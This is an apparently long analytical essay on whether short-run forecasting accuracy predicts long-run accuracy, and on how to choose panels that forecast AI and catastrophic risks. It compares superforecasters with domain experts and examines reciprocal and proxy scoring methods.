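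In Tetlock's 2005 results, by contrast, experts were slightly better than non-experts at telling likely from unlikely events on forecasts of one or two years, but no better on longer ones, mostly of three to five years. On the longer forecasts, the experts' stated probabilities also matched the actual frequencies slightly less well than the non-experts' did. The differences are tiny, and the results are averaged over many topics, so an expert lead on nuclear proliferation could easily be hidden by results on elections and inflation.

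The clearest case of a ranking that reverses over longer horizons comes from language models. In *Is Capability a Liability?*, Merrill, Lee and Karger (2026) had 28 models forecast events in simulated worlds taken from a strategy game. More capable models made better forecasts at the shortest horizon but worse ones at the longest, with the rank correlation between capability and accuracy falling from 0.67 to −0.42. The correlation also reversed with historical data on measles in the United States, from 0.64 for forecasts two weeks ahead to −0.41 at 20 weeks.

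The more capable models were better at spotting rapid growth and expected more of it. This helped until the growth stopped, after which their highest estimates were far too high. On data that grew in a straight line before crashing, they still did better than the less capable models. Even when rapid growth stopped, they did worse only under a score that covers the whole range of possible values. Under the Brier score, which measures accuracy at one threshold at a time, they still did better in the simulated worlds.

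This is weak evidence about human forecasters, because people may not behave like language models. But it shows one way a real skill can improve forecasts over a short period and worsen them over a longer one. An organiser who suspects that a fast-growing trend will break should not assume that the people who have tracked it best so far will also best predict what comes after.

### How much of a screen survives

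Scores on the *Forecasting Proficiency Test* have a correlation of 0.87 with short-run accuracy. Nobody has measured the correlation between short-run and long-run accuracy, so this section assumes a value of 0.5 for illustration.

If the test is related to long-run accuracy only through short-run accuracy, the two figures multiply to 0.43. Without that assumption, the two known correlations only set limits. If *a* is the correlation between the test and short-run accuracy, and *b* the correlation between short-run and long-run accuracy, the remaining correlation must lie in the range

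*ab* ± √((1 − *a*²)(1 − *b*²))

Here *a*² is 0.75 and *b*² is 0.25, so the square root is also 0.43. The test's correlation with long-run accuracy can therefore be anything from 0 to 0.87.

Suppose a panel's organiser admits the top 20% of a large group of applicants, and scores follow a bell curve. The last column shows how far the people admitted would beat the average applicant over the long run, in standard deviations.

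| Case | Correlation with long-run accuracy | Variance explained | Advantage of those admitted |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lowest possible | 0 | 0% | 0 |
| Only through short-run accuracy | 0.43 | 19% | 0.6 |
| Highest possible | 0.87 | 75% | 1.2 |

The true correlation would be above 0.43 if, among people with equal short-run accuracy, those with higher test scores were more accurate over decades, and below 0.43 if they were less accurate. It could be higher if the test measures clear thinking, while short-run accuracy also depends on how closely someone follows the news. The two extremes are unlikely because each would require the test and short-run accuracy together to predict long-run accuracy perfectly.

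The result also depends on the invented correlation of 0.5 between short-run and long-run accuracy. If that correlation were only 0.2, the middle figure would fall to 0.17 and the possible range would run from −0.32 to 0.66, so choosing forecasters with an excellent short-run test could make a long-run panel less accurate.

When a screen is this uncertain, the size of the panel may matter more than who is on it. In the 25-year study, averaging many people's forecasts improved accuracy most at the longest horizon. Tetlock and colleagues suggest that forecasters disagree about the next 5 or 10 years partly because some know things that others do not, but that most of their disagreement about the next 25 years is random error. Averaging cancels out random error regardless of who the forecasters are.

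### Why skill might carry over

Some habits of good forecasters don't depend on how far ahead they are forecasting. They ask how often similar things have happened before (the base rate), and they give probabilities that match how often they turn out to be right. Tetlock and colleagues cite short-run studies in which better forecasters considered more opposing arguments, revised their views more sensibly in response to evidence and made finer distinctions between degrees of uncertainty. Somebody who ignores base rates when forecasting next month's election will probably also ignore them when forecasting the next century.

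A record of accuracy may also show that a person resists wishful or self-serving thinking. According to Big Think, bold predictions bring experts money and attention, colleagues expect agreement, and years of study can leave an expert attached to one theory. Generalists have less invested in any one answer. Such detachment could matter most on long-run questions, because the forecaster will never have to face the result. However, the screen measures it on subjects like foreign elections, and a person who is detached about those may have strong feelings about AI or nuclear weapons.

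Tetlock and colleagues also argue more generally that giving a good track record no weight requires certainty that something has completely broken the link between past and future accuracy, and that such certainty is hard to justify. This is a good reason to give track records some weight, but it does not show how much, because the argument would hold equally well for a small positive correlation as for a large one.

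The 25-year study offers little support for the idea that general forecasting habits still help over decades. The proliferation experts' probabilities matched actual frequencies about as well as the non-experts' did. The experts were more accurate overall because they were much better at telling which countries were likely to build a bomb. One of them wrote in 1997 that India and Pakistan were about to declare themselves nuclear powers and that North Korea was five to ten years away. Judging by the pattern of forecasts, this was common knowledge among the experts but not outside the field. The only long-run advantage on record therefore seems to come more from subject knowledge than from good forecasting technique.

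### Why it might not

Forecasters get better when they can see their mistakes. Someone who answers short-run questions on a forecasting platform may see hundreds of outcomes in a few years, while someone who makes 25-year forecasts will see perhaps two rounds of results in a career. Some of what people learn from quick results may also help only with short-run questions.

Forecasters who expect little change can do well on short-term questions and still be wrong about the long term. If a government has a 2% chance of collapsing each year, a forecaster who always predicts survival will be right 98% of the time on one-year questions. Over 50 years, the chance of at least one collapse is 64%, so the same prediction would be wrong more often than not. Tetlock and colleagues raise a related worry, that the forecasters who do best in ordinary times may be the ones who fail to foresee a rare shock.

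Impatience may also distort forecasts. *Time preference effects in forecasting* (2026) reports signs of this in Metaculus data. In general, the distortion should make people overestimate risks, and it should grow as events become more distant. The data are mostly short-run, so the effect over decades is still a prediction. If the effect is real and some forecasters are more impatient than others, it would change how forecasters rank as well as their average forecast.

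The most sweeping objection concerns the events being forecast. The computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor argue in *AI existential risk probabilities are too unreliable to inform policy* (2024) that a forecaster can defend a probability in only three ways. The first is to count similar cases in the past, as car insurers do. There are no past cases similar to human extinction by AI, and the suggested substitutes, such as animal extinctions or the Industrial Revolution, reveal little about whether humans would lose control of a very capable machine. The second is to calculate the probability from a reliable theory. Astronomers can do this for asteroids because they know how the frequency of impacts falls with size, but nobody has such a theory for AI.

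That leaves personal judgement, which a forecaster can support only with a track record. Narayanan and Kapoor reply that a record in one area does not carry over to one as different as extinction risk. Skill at predicting elections, for example, would not make someone's prediction that aliens will land within a year more credible. They also note that the forecasts vary widely. A quarter of the tournament's AI experts put the chance of extinction by AI at 12% or more, and a quarter put it at 0.25% or less.

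Narayanan and Kapoor add that you cannot tell from an ordinary track record whether someone overestimates rare events. They compare a forecaster who knows the true probability of everything with one who is identical except for never going below 1%. If the two answer different questions, they calculate, it would take about a hundred million forecasts under the logarithmic rule, and a trillion under the Brier score, for the better forecaster to have a 95% chance of getting the better score.

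Those numbers apply when the two answer different questions. If they answer the same ones, luck affects both scores in much the same way, so far fewer questions are needed. Under the same assumptions, that means about 100,000 with either rule, or about 1,000 if every question concerned an event with a true probability below 1%. No forecasting tournament has come close to that, but a project that deliberately collected unlikely short-run events could reach it. Such a project would still have to show that skill at forecasting rare events in general extends to forecasting human extinction.

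Narayanan and Kapoor conclude that governments should not base policy on these probabilities, and especially should not use them to justify restricting AI development. Their essay also states that such restrictions are unnecessary and likely to increase existential risk. A reader objected that someone who thinks the risk is unknowable has no basis for being confident about that. The reader added that if governments should choose policies that work well even when the risk is negligible, they should also check that those policies work well when it is high.

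The essay sets aside the reasons forecasts might be too low, on the grounds that the burden of proof falls on those who want to restrict people's freedom. This is a reasonable view of how governments should justify their actions, but it has no bearing on how large the risk is. A government that ignores the forecasts still has to decide how much to spend on preventing a catastrophe, and any amount reflects some guess about the danger.

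Narayanan and Kapoor accept that people who have predicted AI milestones well, such as scores on particular tests or effects on the economy, will probably continue to do so, because those events are neither unique nor rare. This exception to their argument is the most useful part of the essay for choosing a panel. They are less consistent about extinction. They write that if anyone's figures deserve weight, it should be the superforecasters', because research has found that trained forecasters outperform domain experts. But that research mostly covers geopolitical questions over months, so their preference assumes that skill transfers to extinction questions, which the rest of their argument denies.

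## Who has been more accurate on the questions that have resolved so far?

Neither superforecasters nor experts have been clearly more accurate overall. By September 2025, 38 of the 2022 tournament's 172 questions had known outcomes, and the Forecasting Research Institute found that the two groups had been almost equally accurate on them. (The tournament set 59 questions, so the 172 presumably counts each forecast date separately.) The 38 questions covered AI, renewable energy, carbon capture, nuclear weapons and bioweapons.

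The most accurate group of participants beat the least accurate by 0.18 standard deviations, which was not statistically significant. If scores follow a bell curve, a random member of the better group would beat a random member of the worse one about 55% of the time. The true difference could be somewhat larger, because the margin of error with 80 experts and 89 superforecasters is roughly 0.3 standard deviations. It is wider for smaller groups, such as the specialists in one field.

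Educated members of the public did much worse, scoring 1.82 standard deviations below the median tournament participant, which is equivalent to falling from the 50th percentile to the 3rd. Either screen therefore produced a much better panel than asking the public would have. Part of the gap, though, came from the tournament itself, which gave participants months to think, teammates to argue with and prizes for accuracy.

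On the questions resolved so far, taking the median of participants' forecasts improved accuracy much more than choosing the right group did. The median was about one standard deviation more accurate than a typical individual's forecast, a difference more than five times as large as the gap in accuracy between the best and worst groups.

The individual forecasters also did no better than if they had simply predicted no change or extended the current trend. Even the median forecast did not beat extending the trend, and there is only weak evidence that it did slightly better than predicting no change. The institute says this is because many questions were about unlikely events that did not happen or quantities that change slowly. In the 25-year study, forecasts about nuclear weapons also did little better than predicting no change in the first five years, but their advantage was much larger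 later.

This makes the scores less useful for choosing people. Someone who always expects the world to stay the same would have looked like a strong forecaster on these 38 questions but could do badly on questions that span a century.

### Experts did better on AI and worse on climate technology

The groups had similar scores overall, but not on every topic. For four measures of AI progress, the institute reported the probability each group had given to the actual outcome. Three were the benchmarks MATH (competition mathematics problems), MMLU (multiple-choice questions in dozens of subjects) and QuALITY (comprehension of long texts). The fourth was gold-medal performance at the International Mathematical Olympiad, which AI systems reached in July 2025.

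| Observed outcome | Domain experts | Superforecasters |
|---|---|---|
| Score on MATH | 21.4% | 9.3% |
| Score on MMLU | 25% | 7.2% |
| Score on QuALITY | 43.5% | 20.1% |
| Olympiad gold | 8.6% | 2.3% |
| Average | 24.6% | 9.7% |

The experts were closer on all four questions, but neither group did well. If we treat each figure as a forecast on a yes-or-no question, the experts' average Brier score is 0.58 and the superforecasters' is 0.82. Answering 50% every time would have scored 0.25.

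On climate technology, both groups expected too much progress, and the experts were further off:

| Quantity in 2024 | Expert median | Superforecaster median | Actual |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cost of hydrogen made with renewable electricity, per kg | $3.50 | $4.50 | $7.50 |
| CO₂ captured directly from the air, million tonnes a year | 0.60 | 0.32 | 0.01 |

For carbon capture, the superforecasters' figure was 32 times too high and the experts' was 60 times too high.

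The experts expected faster progress in both AI and climate technology than the superforecasters did. AI then moved faster than either group had expected, and climate technology moved more slowly. The experts may know things about their fields that outsiders miss, or people who devote a career to a technology may tend to be optimistic about it. Both explanations fit the AI results, but only the second fits the climate results.

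An organiser who had recruited only subject experts in 2022 would have got better forecasts about AI but worse ones about hydrogen, and it would have been hard to know in advance on which subject the experts would do better.

### Accurate forecasters did not agree about 2100

The institute also divided participants into four equal groups by short-run accuracy and compared the groups' median estimates of various risks by 2100. The most accurate group was no more or less worried than the least accurate, and the correlations between accuracy and the risk estimates were all close to zero and not statistically significant.

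In the tournament, the forecasters with the best scores on the resolved questions did not share a view on AI risk. People sometimes argue that we should worry less about AI because the best forecasters do, but these results don't support that argument.

The finding does not show whether short-run skill carries over to long-run questions. If it carried over perfectly, and the right estimate of some risk were near the middle of the participants' answers, the people most accurate on short-run questions would cluster around that estimate, while the least accurate would be scattered above and below it. Short-run accuracy would then have no correlation with how high people's estimates were, just as it would if skill did not carry over at all.

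One could look for that clustering by checking whether accurate forecasters' estimates of long-run risk are less spread out than other forecasters'. But even a narrow spread would not prove them right, since they might agree because of a shared habit, such as avoiding extreme answers, and only outcomes can show that their skill transfers to long-run questions.

Luck in the short-run scores also makes any real relationship between skill and beliefs about risk harder to see. In the IARPA contest described earlier, lasting differences between people accounted for about 54% of the variation in scores over 27 questions. If the tournament's scores were equally reliable, a true correlation of 0.3 would appear as about 0.22 (0.3 times the square root of 0.54). Many participants answered only some of the 38 questions, so their scores may be less reliable than that.

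Murphy and colleagues found a similar result for the general public in the Longitudinal Expert AI Panel. Members of the public who had forecast accurately in other studies did not systematically expect more or less AI progress than those who had not.

### Biologists who underestimated AI

The tournament's biological experts were few and mostly junior. In 2025, the Forecasting Research Institute published results from a panel with much stronger credentials in *Forecasting biosecurity risks from large language models and the efficacy of safeguards*. The institute recruited 46 experts from the faculty of top-ranked molecular biology laboratories, members of the Engineering Biology Research Consortium, attendees of major workshops on AI and biosecurity, and staff of think tanks that study biosecurity. About 78% had a doctorate, and 59% reported expertise in both biosecurity and laboratory biology.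 The institute also invited 22 generalists with strong records in geopolitical forecasting tournaments.

The panel's median expert estimated a 0.3% risk that humans would cause, by accident or on purpose, an epidemic killing more than 100,000 people in 2028. The institute then asked how this risk would change if AI reached various capabilities, including matching the best of five teams of virologists on the Virology Capabilities Test, a test of solving problems in laboratory experiments. Assuming AI could match that team, the median expert's estimate rose to 1.5%, and the generalists' answers were similar.

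According to *Forecasting LLM-Enabled Biorisk and the Efficacy of Safeguards*, the study's main report, the median respondent thought AI would not reach this level until after 2030. The institute and SecureBio, a biosecurity organisation, then tested existing models. OpenAI's o3 matched the top team in April 2025. AI had probably also reached a second capability on the list, strong performance on long written questions about biological threats.

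The mistake affects the risk estimate as well as the date. Experts who gave 0.3% were assuming that AI would probably not reach this level by 2028. They had forecast a risk about five times higher if it did, as o3 has. They might not have accepted the higher figure, since such an early pass may mean that the test was easier than they had thought. In another scenario, in which AI helped half of all non-experts to make influenza virus, they put the risk at 1.25%, falling to 0.4% if AI companies adopted protections and DNA suppliers had to screen orders.

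The generalists made the same error about timing, so the result does not favour either group. It shows how hard it is to decide what counts as domain expertise. Biologists know what a virology test measures and how dangerous it would be for novices to have that knowledge. But when an AI model will pass the test is a question about AI, and the institute did not recruit the biologists for their knowledge of AI.

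### Forecasts of a laboratory trial

The superforecasters were more accurate in the next biological comparison. In 2025, Active Site, a nonprofit that evaluates AI's effects on biology, ran a randomised trial with 153 novices. Half could use only the internet, and the other half could also use AI models. Over eight weeks, they tried to complete three core laboratory tasks with very little instruction.

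Before the results were known, the institute asked 30 superforecasters, 30 biosecurity experts and 17 virology experts what would happen. Parry, Williams and colleagues, in *How Well Did Superforecasters and Experts Predict Wet Lab Skill Uplift*, reported the results:

| Share of novices completing all three tasks | Internet only | Internet and AI |
|---|---|---|
| Median superforecaster | 8% | 16% |
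| Median virology expert | 30% | 40% |
| Median of all forecasters | 12% | 27% |
| Actual | 6.6% | 5.2% |

The median biosecurity expert's forecasts fell between those of the superforecasters and the virologists.

All three groups overestimated how many novices would succeed with AI, and the virologists were furthest off. The virologists also badly overestimated how many would succeed without AI, although that question was about their own field. Perhaps people who have done laboratory work for years forget how hard it is to learn.

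With 17 virologists and 30 people in each of the other groups, the differences between the groups' forecasts were not statistically significant. Parry and colleagues repeatedly resampled the forecasters, and in more than 75% of the samples superforecasters had the lowest median, followed by biosecurity experts and then virologists. This order is more likely than not to be real, but it could still be due to chance.

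The trial's result is also uncertain. If the two groups of novices were about the same size, about five people succeeded without AI (6.6%) and about four with it (5.2%). Four successes among 77 people are compatible with a true success rate between about 1% and 13%. The virologists' 40% is far above that range, and the superforecasters' 16% is just above it.

Parry and colleagues also scored everyone on 12 questions about the trial and identified the 15 most accurate people. Ten were superforecasters, five were biosecurity experts and none was a virologist. If accuracy were unrelated to which group people belonged to, we would expect about six superforecasters, six biosecurity experts and three virologists.

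The 15 most accurate respondents gave a median probability of 0.18% for a large human-caused outbreak in 2028, slightly lower than the whole sample's 0.3%. Estimates varied widely in both groups, and the middle half of all respondents ranged from 0.005% to 1%. Knowing that someone had forecast the trial well therefore told you little about their estimate of the risk.

Learning the results changed the estimates of outbreak risk only modestly. Of the 65 people who answered a second survey three months later, 26 lowered their estimate, 30 left it unchanged and nine raised it. The median fell from 0.3% to 0.2%. People who had been wrong about the trial could reasonably keep their estimates mostly the same, because an outbreak depends on more than whether novices succeed in one laboratory.

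The forecasters who expected the most from AI were the most accurate on the 2022 questions about written benchmarks, but those who expected the least were the most accurate about the trial. A panel chosen for correctly predicting rapid progress on benchmarks might therefore overestimate how much the same models help people in practice.

### Mathematics, coding and the expert panel

Some of the forecasts by the Longitudinal Expert AI Panel (LEAP) are already out of date. The most striking example concerns the Millennium Prize Problems, seven mathematical problems for which the Clay Mathematics Institute offers $1 million each. Only one had been solved when panelists forecast, in their second survey, whether AI would solve another or substantially help to do so. According to the panel's report, LEAP's *Wave 2* (2025), the survey ran from 18 August to 15 September 2025, and its respondents included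 277 experts and 58 superforecasters.

| Deadline (end of year) | Median expert | Middle half of experts |
|---|---|---|
| 2027 | 10% | 3% to 20% |
| 2030 | 20% | 10% to 50% |
| 2040 | 60% | 30% to 81% |

Murphy and colleagues describe the superforecasters' answers as largely similar to the experts' at all three dates.

The first solution came about a year later, in September 2026, when OpenAI released one to the problem on the Navier–Stokes equations, which describe the flow of fluids. On 20 November, the Anthropic mathematician Levent Alpöge announced a proof of the Riemann hypothesis, a conjecture about the distribution of prime numbers. He had found the proof while working with the company's AI model Claude. Kai Williams (2026) reports in *An Anthropic mathematician just solved math's most famous problem* that the proof is 17 million lines long in Lean, a language in which computers can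 check mathematical arguments. On 21 November, independent mathematicians announced that several proof-checking programs had confirmed every step.

The panel's question may not have formally resolved yet. It requires a credible report from the Clay Institute that AI found a solution, or that people found one and testify that AI helped substantially. In the second case, most of a panel of five specialist mathematicians must also agree that AI's contribution was original and important, and that people probably could not have made it without AI. AIAIAI.FYI's *Clay Institute says Anthropic's Riemann proof is historic but withholds $1 million* (2026) reports that the institute will not pay for the proof until mathematicians understand and broadly accept it.

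Some panelists gave low figures because the prize rules require a wait of at least two years after publication. The question was about a reported solution, not the award of the prize, so the wait need not have affected their forecasts. Others doubted the technology, including a mathematician who wrote that current AI did not seem capable of this kind of creative work at all. Many who gave high figures cited a statement by the head of Google DeepMind that his company was close to solving one of the problems. Sceptics dismissed the statement as corporate promotion.

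One surprise does not prove that 10% was a bad forecast, since events with a 10% chance should happen one time in ten. But the panel also underestimated progress in coding. In late 2025, the median expert expected the best AI score on a hard programming test to be 14% in 2026 and 33% by the end of 2030. The Forecasting Research Institute's *What Experts and Superforecasters Think About the Future of AI Research* reports that OpenAI's GPT-5.2 reached 33% soon after the survey closed. A reader pointed out that the test set had only 15 problems, so the model solved five.

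In spring 2026, the panel forecast the length of the longest software tasks that AI would complete with 80% reliability by the end of the year, measured by how long the tasks take a human expert. The median forecast was 3.4 hours among experts and 3.5 hours among superforecasters. The Forecasting Research Institute notes that a preview of Anthropic's Mythos model reached 3 hours and 6 minutes on 8 May, before the survey had closed.

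Forecasters do not always underestimate AI. Epoch AI checked a separate survey about 2025 and found that its median forecasts were about right on tests of AI research and advanced mathematics, but 20 percentage points too low on a cybersecurity test.

None of these results gives the experts or the superforecasters a clear lead. The experts' advantage on AI in 2022 may have been temporary, because superforecasters have since raised their expectations more than experts have.

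### How much can four AI questions show?

The best evidence for recruiting AI experts is still their lead on the tournament's four AI measures. If an organiser initially thought experts and superforecasters were equally likely to be the better guide to AI, each outcome would shift those odds by the ratio of the probabilities the two groups gave it. For olympiad gold, experts gave 8.6% and superforecasters 2.3%, a ratio of about 3.7. Multiplying all four ratios gives odds of about 65 to 1 in favour of the experts.

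That calculation treats the four outcomes as independent, which they are not. Better language models raise scores on mathematics, general knowledge and reading together, so a group that underestimated the models would be wrong on every test. As a rough correction, *n* outcomes with an average correlation of *ρ* count as

*n* / (1 + (*n* − 1)*ρ*)

independent ones. The correlations below are invented:

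| Correlation between outcomes | Equivalent independent outcomes | Odds favouring experts |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 4 | 65 to 1 |
| 0.5 | 1.6 | 5 to 1 |
| 0.8 | 1.2 | 3.4 to 1 |
| 1 | 1 | 2.8 to 1 |

Odds of 3 to 1 are a reason to include AI experts on a panel about AI progress, but they are too weak to justify leaving superforecasters out, especially given the results of the laboratory trial.

Forecasts of AI progress are also weak evidence about extinction risk. In the 2023 adversarial collaboration, the skeptics gave a 90% chance that AI would outperform humans in nearly all economically relevant work by 2100, but only a 0.12% chance of an existential catastrophe. Even if all of that risk depended on such AI, becoming certain that it would arrive would raise their estimate only to 0.13%. Faster progress could raise it further by leaving less time to prepare.

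The tournament's next large set of questions resolves in 2030. One asks whether the philosopher Nick Bostrom will have affirmed by then that artificial general intelligence exists. The experts gave this a 9% chance and the superforecasters 1%. If he has, the result will favour the experts by 9 to 1, but if he has not, it will favour the superforecasters by only 1.09 to 1. Other questions cover global temperature, employment, disease outbreaks and the use of nuclear weapons. Their outcomes should be less closely linked than four AI test scores, so each will add more to the comparison.

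## Can forecasters be judged on questions that will not resolve in time?

If AI caused human extinction, nobody would be left to score the forecasts. They could be scored only if humanity survived, and survival would favour the superforecasters' forecast of 0.38% over the AI experts' 3% by a factor of only about 1.027.

Suppose there were many comparable, independent events with these two forecasts, and none of them happened. The factors would multiply, so the number of events needed to favour the lower forecast by ten to one is

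ln(10) / ln(1.027) ≈ 86

If the true probability were 3% each time, there would still be a 7% chance of 86 non-events in a row. A single catastrophe would favour the higher forecast by about 8 to 1, cancelling the evidence from about 78 non-events.

There is only one 21st century, and waiting for part of it helps even less. The forecasts of extinction by AI in this table come from Hadshar:

| Deadline | Median AI expert | Median superforecaster | Factor by which survival favours the superforecaster |
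|---|---|---|---|
| 2030 | 0.02% | 0.0001% | 1.0002 |
| 2050 | 1.1% | 0.03% | 1.011 |
| 2100 | 3% | 0.38% | 1.027 |

Before any questions resolve, organisers can check whether a person's forecasts for different periods are consistent with each other, but this mostly tests arithmetic. To judge accuracy, researchers have tried replacing the missing outcome with another group's forecasts, the crowd's combined forecast, or answers to other questions.

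### Paying people to predict each other

Karger, Monrad and colleagues (2021), in *Reciprocal Scoring*, proposed paying forecasters to predict one another's answers:

1. The organiser recruits people with strong forecasting records and divides them into two teams that cannot communicate.
2. Each person predicts the other team's median forecast.
3. Once both teams have answered, the organiser pays each person more the smaller the squared gap between their prediction and that median.

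The payment does not depend on the truth, so the method works only if careful research is the best way to guess what the other team will say. In the paper's example, Anna, Bob and Charlie estimate how many people pandemics will kill over the next century and win a prize only if their answers match. They can answer 0 without thinking, 100 million after a quick search, or 500 million after serious modelling. If all three answer 0, none of them can gain by changing their answer alone, so agreeing on the lazy answer can be as stable as agreeing on the carefully modelled one.

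Suppose that Anna always does the modelling, the others know that someone will, and everyone expects careful work to lead to the same answer. Bob and Charlie then have to do the work too to match her. But careful people do not reach the same answer on AI risk. The tournament's experts and superforecasters exchanged arguments for months, and their forecasts remained far apart.

The paper also gives a more general model, in which forecasters care about both the truth and the prize. If *α* is the weight they put on the truth and *π* the weight they put on the prize, their best answer is

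(*α* × own estimate + *π* × expected answer of the others) / (*α* + *π*)

When forecasters expect the others to be unbiased, the two quantities in the formula are equal and the honest answer is best. But if a forecaster believes the risk is 3%, expects the others to say 0.4%, and cares three times as much about the prize as about the truth, the best answer is (3 + 3 × 0.4) ÷ 4, or about 1%. A bigger prize would move the best answer closer to 0.4%.

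Karger and colleagues reply that forecasters have little reason to expect bias from a team with strong records. That is plausible for next year's elections but less so for AI risk, where Samotsvety and the superforecasters both have excellent records and give very different estimates.

Forecasters might also ignore evidence that they think the other team has missed. The paper suggests using large teams that share information. If each of 50 people independently has a 10% chance of finding a document, the chance that they all miss it is only 0.5% (0.9 to the power of 50). But the person who finds it must still persuade enough teammates to move the median, so an unpopular argument could have little effect even if everyone has read it.

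### Does the payment make people more accurate?

Karger and colleagues tested the incentive on questions that resolved within a month. In June 2021, they asked online workers ten questions about the end of that month, on subjects such as COVID-19 cases, the weather and oil prices. After exclusions, 1,284 people remained in three randomly assigned groups. In one group, the five most accurate forecasters would win $100 each. In another, the prizes would go to the five whose forecasts came closest to those of a panel of superforecasters. The control group's prizes would go to people drawn at random.

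Each participant gave a central estimate and four other percentiles for every question. The table shows the median participant's error, measured in standard deviations of the control group's scores. More negative numbers are better.

| Group | People | Central estimates only | All five percentiles |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random prizes | 433 | −0.34 | −0.32 |
| Prizes for accuracy | 423 | −0.53 | −0.61 |
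| Prizes for matching superforecasters | 428 | −0.52 | −0.51 |
| Superforecasters, with prizes for accuracy | 17 | −0.87 | −0.82 |

On central estimates, people paid to match superforecasters (reciprocal scoring) did about as well as people paid for accuracy, and both did better than the control group. Across all five percentiles, reciprocal scoring was slightly worse than paying for accuracy, and the difference was statistically significant. Reciprocal scoring also looks slightly worse when groups are compared by average rather than median. On central estimates, paying for accuracy improved the average score by 0.18 and reciprocal scoring by 0.12, but the experiment was too small to rule out that this difference was due to chance.

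The experiment shows that reciprocal scoring can make people try harder when the panel they have to match is accurate. It did not test whether the people with the best reciprocal scores were the best forecasters, which an organiser needs to know when choosing a panel.

In a second study, two teams of about a dozen skilled forecasters spent two weeks in the summer of 2020 estimating US deaths from COVID-19 and how 13 policies, such as a federal mask mandate, would change that number. The teams did not communicate, yet their rankings of the policies by lives saved in 2020 had a correlation of 0.83.

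The two teams agreed with each other but underestimated the number of deaths. Their combined median forecast for 2020 was 280,000, and just under 379,000 people died. For 2021, the median was about 110,000, but nearly 317,000 people had already died by late September. Both teams drew on the same kinds of published models and news reports, so they could easily make the same mistakes. Under reciprocal scoring, a forecaster who had correctly expected 379,000 deaths in 2020 would have lost money by saying so.

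Most participants seem to have answered honestly. Of the 19 who completed a survey afterwards, 12 said they had always reported their exact beliefs. The other seven said they had sometimes reported something else, and put the average difference at about 15%.

### Comparing forecasts with the crowd's

In proxy scoring, participants forecast the event itself and do not have to predict other people's answers. The organiser scores each forecast by its squared distance from the crowd's combined forecast, which stands in for the outcome.

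Witkowski, Atanasov and colleagues (2017), in *Proper Proxy Scoring Rules*, show when this rewards honesty. Let *q* be the true probability and *y* a person's forecast, and suppose that the proxy is on average too high by *b*, with variance *v*. The expected penalty is

(*y* − *q* − *b*)² + *v*

The variance adds the same amount to everyone's penalty, so random errors in the proxy don't favour anyone on average. But the penalty is smallest when *y* equals *q* + *b*, so the truth is the best answer only if the proxy has no bias. If the crowd leans one way, a forecaster scores best by leaning the same way.

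The researchers used data from the third year of the Good Judgment Project. They took the forecasts that 426 people made in the first week of 98 questions and averaged them for each question. Such averages tend to be too cautious, because each person has only part of the available information, so the researchers pushed them towards 0% or 100%. If *m* is the average, their proxy was

*m*² / (*m*² + (1 − *m*)²)

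An average of 70% becomes about 84%.

The researchers then took 210 pairs of forecasters who had at least 60 questions in common. For each pair, they used up to 30 questions to guess which forecaster was better, then checked the guess by scoring both forecasters on the actual outcomes of another 30. They repeated this with many random choices of questions.

With 30 questions, proxy scores picked the same winner as the check 65% of the time. Scores based on actual outcomes did so 71% of the time. Luck affects the check as well, so neither method could agree with it every time. If two independent sets of 30 outcomes agree 71% of the time, and each picks the truly better forecaster with probability *c*, then

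*c*² + (1 − *c*)² = 0.71

which gives a *c* of about 82%. The same reasoning implies that proxy scores picked the better forecaster about 73% of the time.

Witkowski and colleagues describe this as 89% of the performance of ordinary scoring (73 ÷ 82). That figure is generous, because a coin toss would be right half the time. Proxy scoring did 23 percentage points better than a coin toss and ordinary scoring did 32 points better, so the proxy gave about 72% of the benefit. *The Forecasting Proficiency Test* describes methods that rely on other people's forecasts as almost as effective as scoring against results, which is a little optimistic given these numbers.

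Still, 73% is impressive for a method that needs no outcomes. With four questions or fewer, proxy scores did slightly better than scores based on actual outcomes, probably because a single surprising event cannot distort them. With more questions, proxy scores fell behind and seemed to be levelling off at a lower level. Asking more questions reduces the effect of luck without removing a bias that the whole crowd shares.

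If an organiser used the same proxy for extinction, the formula would turn a crowd average of 3% into about 0.1%, so a forecaster who agreed exactly with the crowd would score worse than one who gave a figure 30 times lower. The researchers took this adjustment from earlier geopolitical questions, where it improved accuracy, but nobody knows whether crowds are too cautious about extinction or already too extreme.

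### Good predictors of others were less worried

The 2022 tournament used reciprocal scoring on questions with deadlines after 2030. Participants gave their own forecasts and separately predicted what experts and superforecasters would say. Separating the two let participants disagree openly with the majority without losing money, but the score did not directly reward the accuracy of their own long-run forecasts.

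The Forecasting Research Institute calls skill at these predictions "intersubjective accuracy", and found that people with more of it gave lower estimates of catastrophe and extinction from every cause. Hadshar reports that this held within both groups. The table compares everyone with the top fifth of each group by intersubjective accuracy:

| Median forecast for 2100 | All superforecasters | Top fifth of superforecasters | All AI experts | Top fifth of experts |
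|---|---|---|---|---|
| Catastrophe caused by AI | 2.13% | 1.82% | 12% | 3% |
| Extinction caused by AI | 0.38% | 0.088% | 3% | 0.24% |

The difference is very large for the experts. Those who were best at predicting other people put the risk of extinction by AI below the ordinary superforecaster's figure. But there were only five of these experts, compared with 16 superforecasters in the top fifth, so one or two different people could have changed the experts' median a great deal.

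If people who are good at predicting other people's forecasts are also good at predicting events, the result is a reason to believe the lower estimates. Hadshar notes some evidence that reciprocal scores correlate with short-run accuracy, but it is not known whether they correlate with long-run accuracy.

A less flattering explanation is that people often assume others think as they do. In their journal article on the tournament, Karger and colleagues report that participants who believed strongly in AI risk overestimated other people's long-range forecasts. This mistake lowers a person's intersubjective score whether or not they are right about AI. Most forecasts were low, so people with low estimates who assumed that others agreed with them would have been roughly right about others' forecasts.

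The choice of scoring rule could strengthen this effect. Suppose the true median is 0.38%, and the rule uses the squared gap in percentage points, as in the COVID-19 study. A guess of 0.038% is off by about 0.34 points, and a guess of 3.8% is off by about 3.4 points. Both are off by a factor of ten, but the higher guess gets 100 times the penalty. Scoring the logarithms of the guesses would penalize the two errors equally.

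The Forecasting Research Institute found almost no correlation between short-run accuracy and estimates of long-run risk, which is a further reason for caution. If low estimates were mainly a sign of forecasting skill, the people who forecast real events best should also have given lower estimates. Luck over 38 questions could hide a modest relationship. But in the same tournament, people's views on risk were measurably related to their intersubjective accuracy and not to their actual accuracy. This suggests that the intersubjective score partly measured familiarity with the other participants' opinions.

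### Whose opinion is the right answer?

Superforecasters had better intersubjective scores than experts overall. Hadshar explains that the two groups predicted experts' views about equally well, and superforecasters did better only at predicting other superforecasters' views. Superforecasters are a fairly small social group and have spent a lot of time discussing forecasts with each other, so an AI expert who had never met one was at a disadvantage unrelated to their knowledge of AI.

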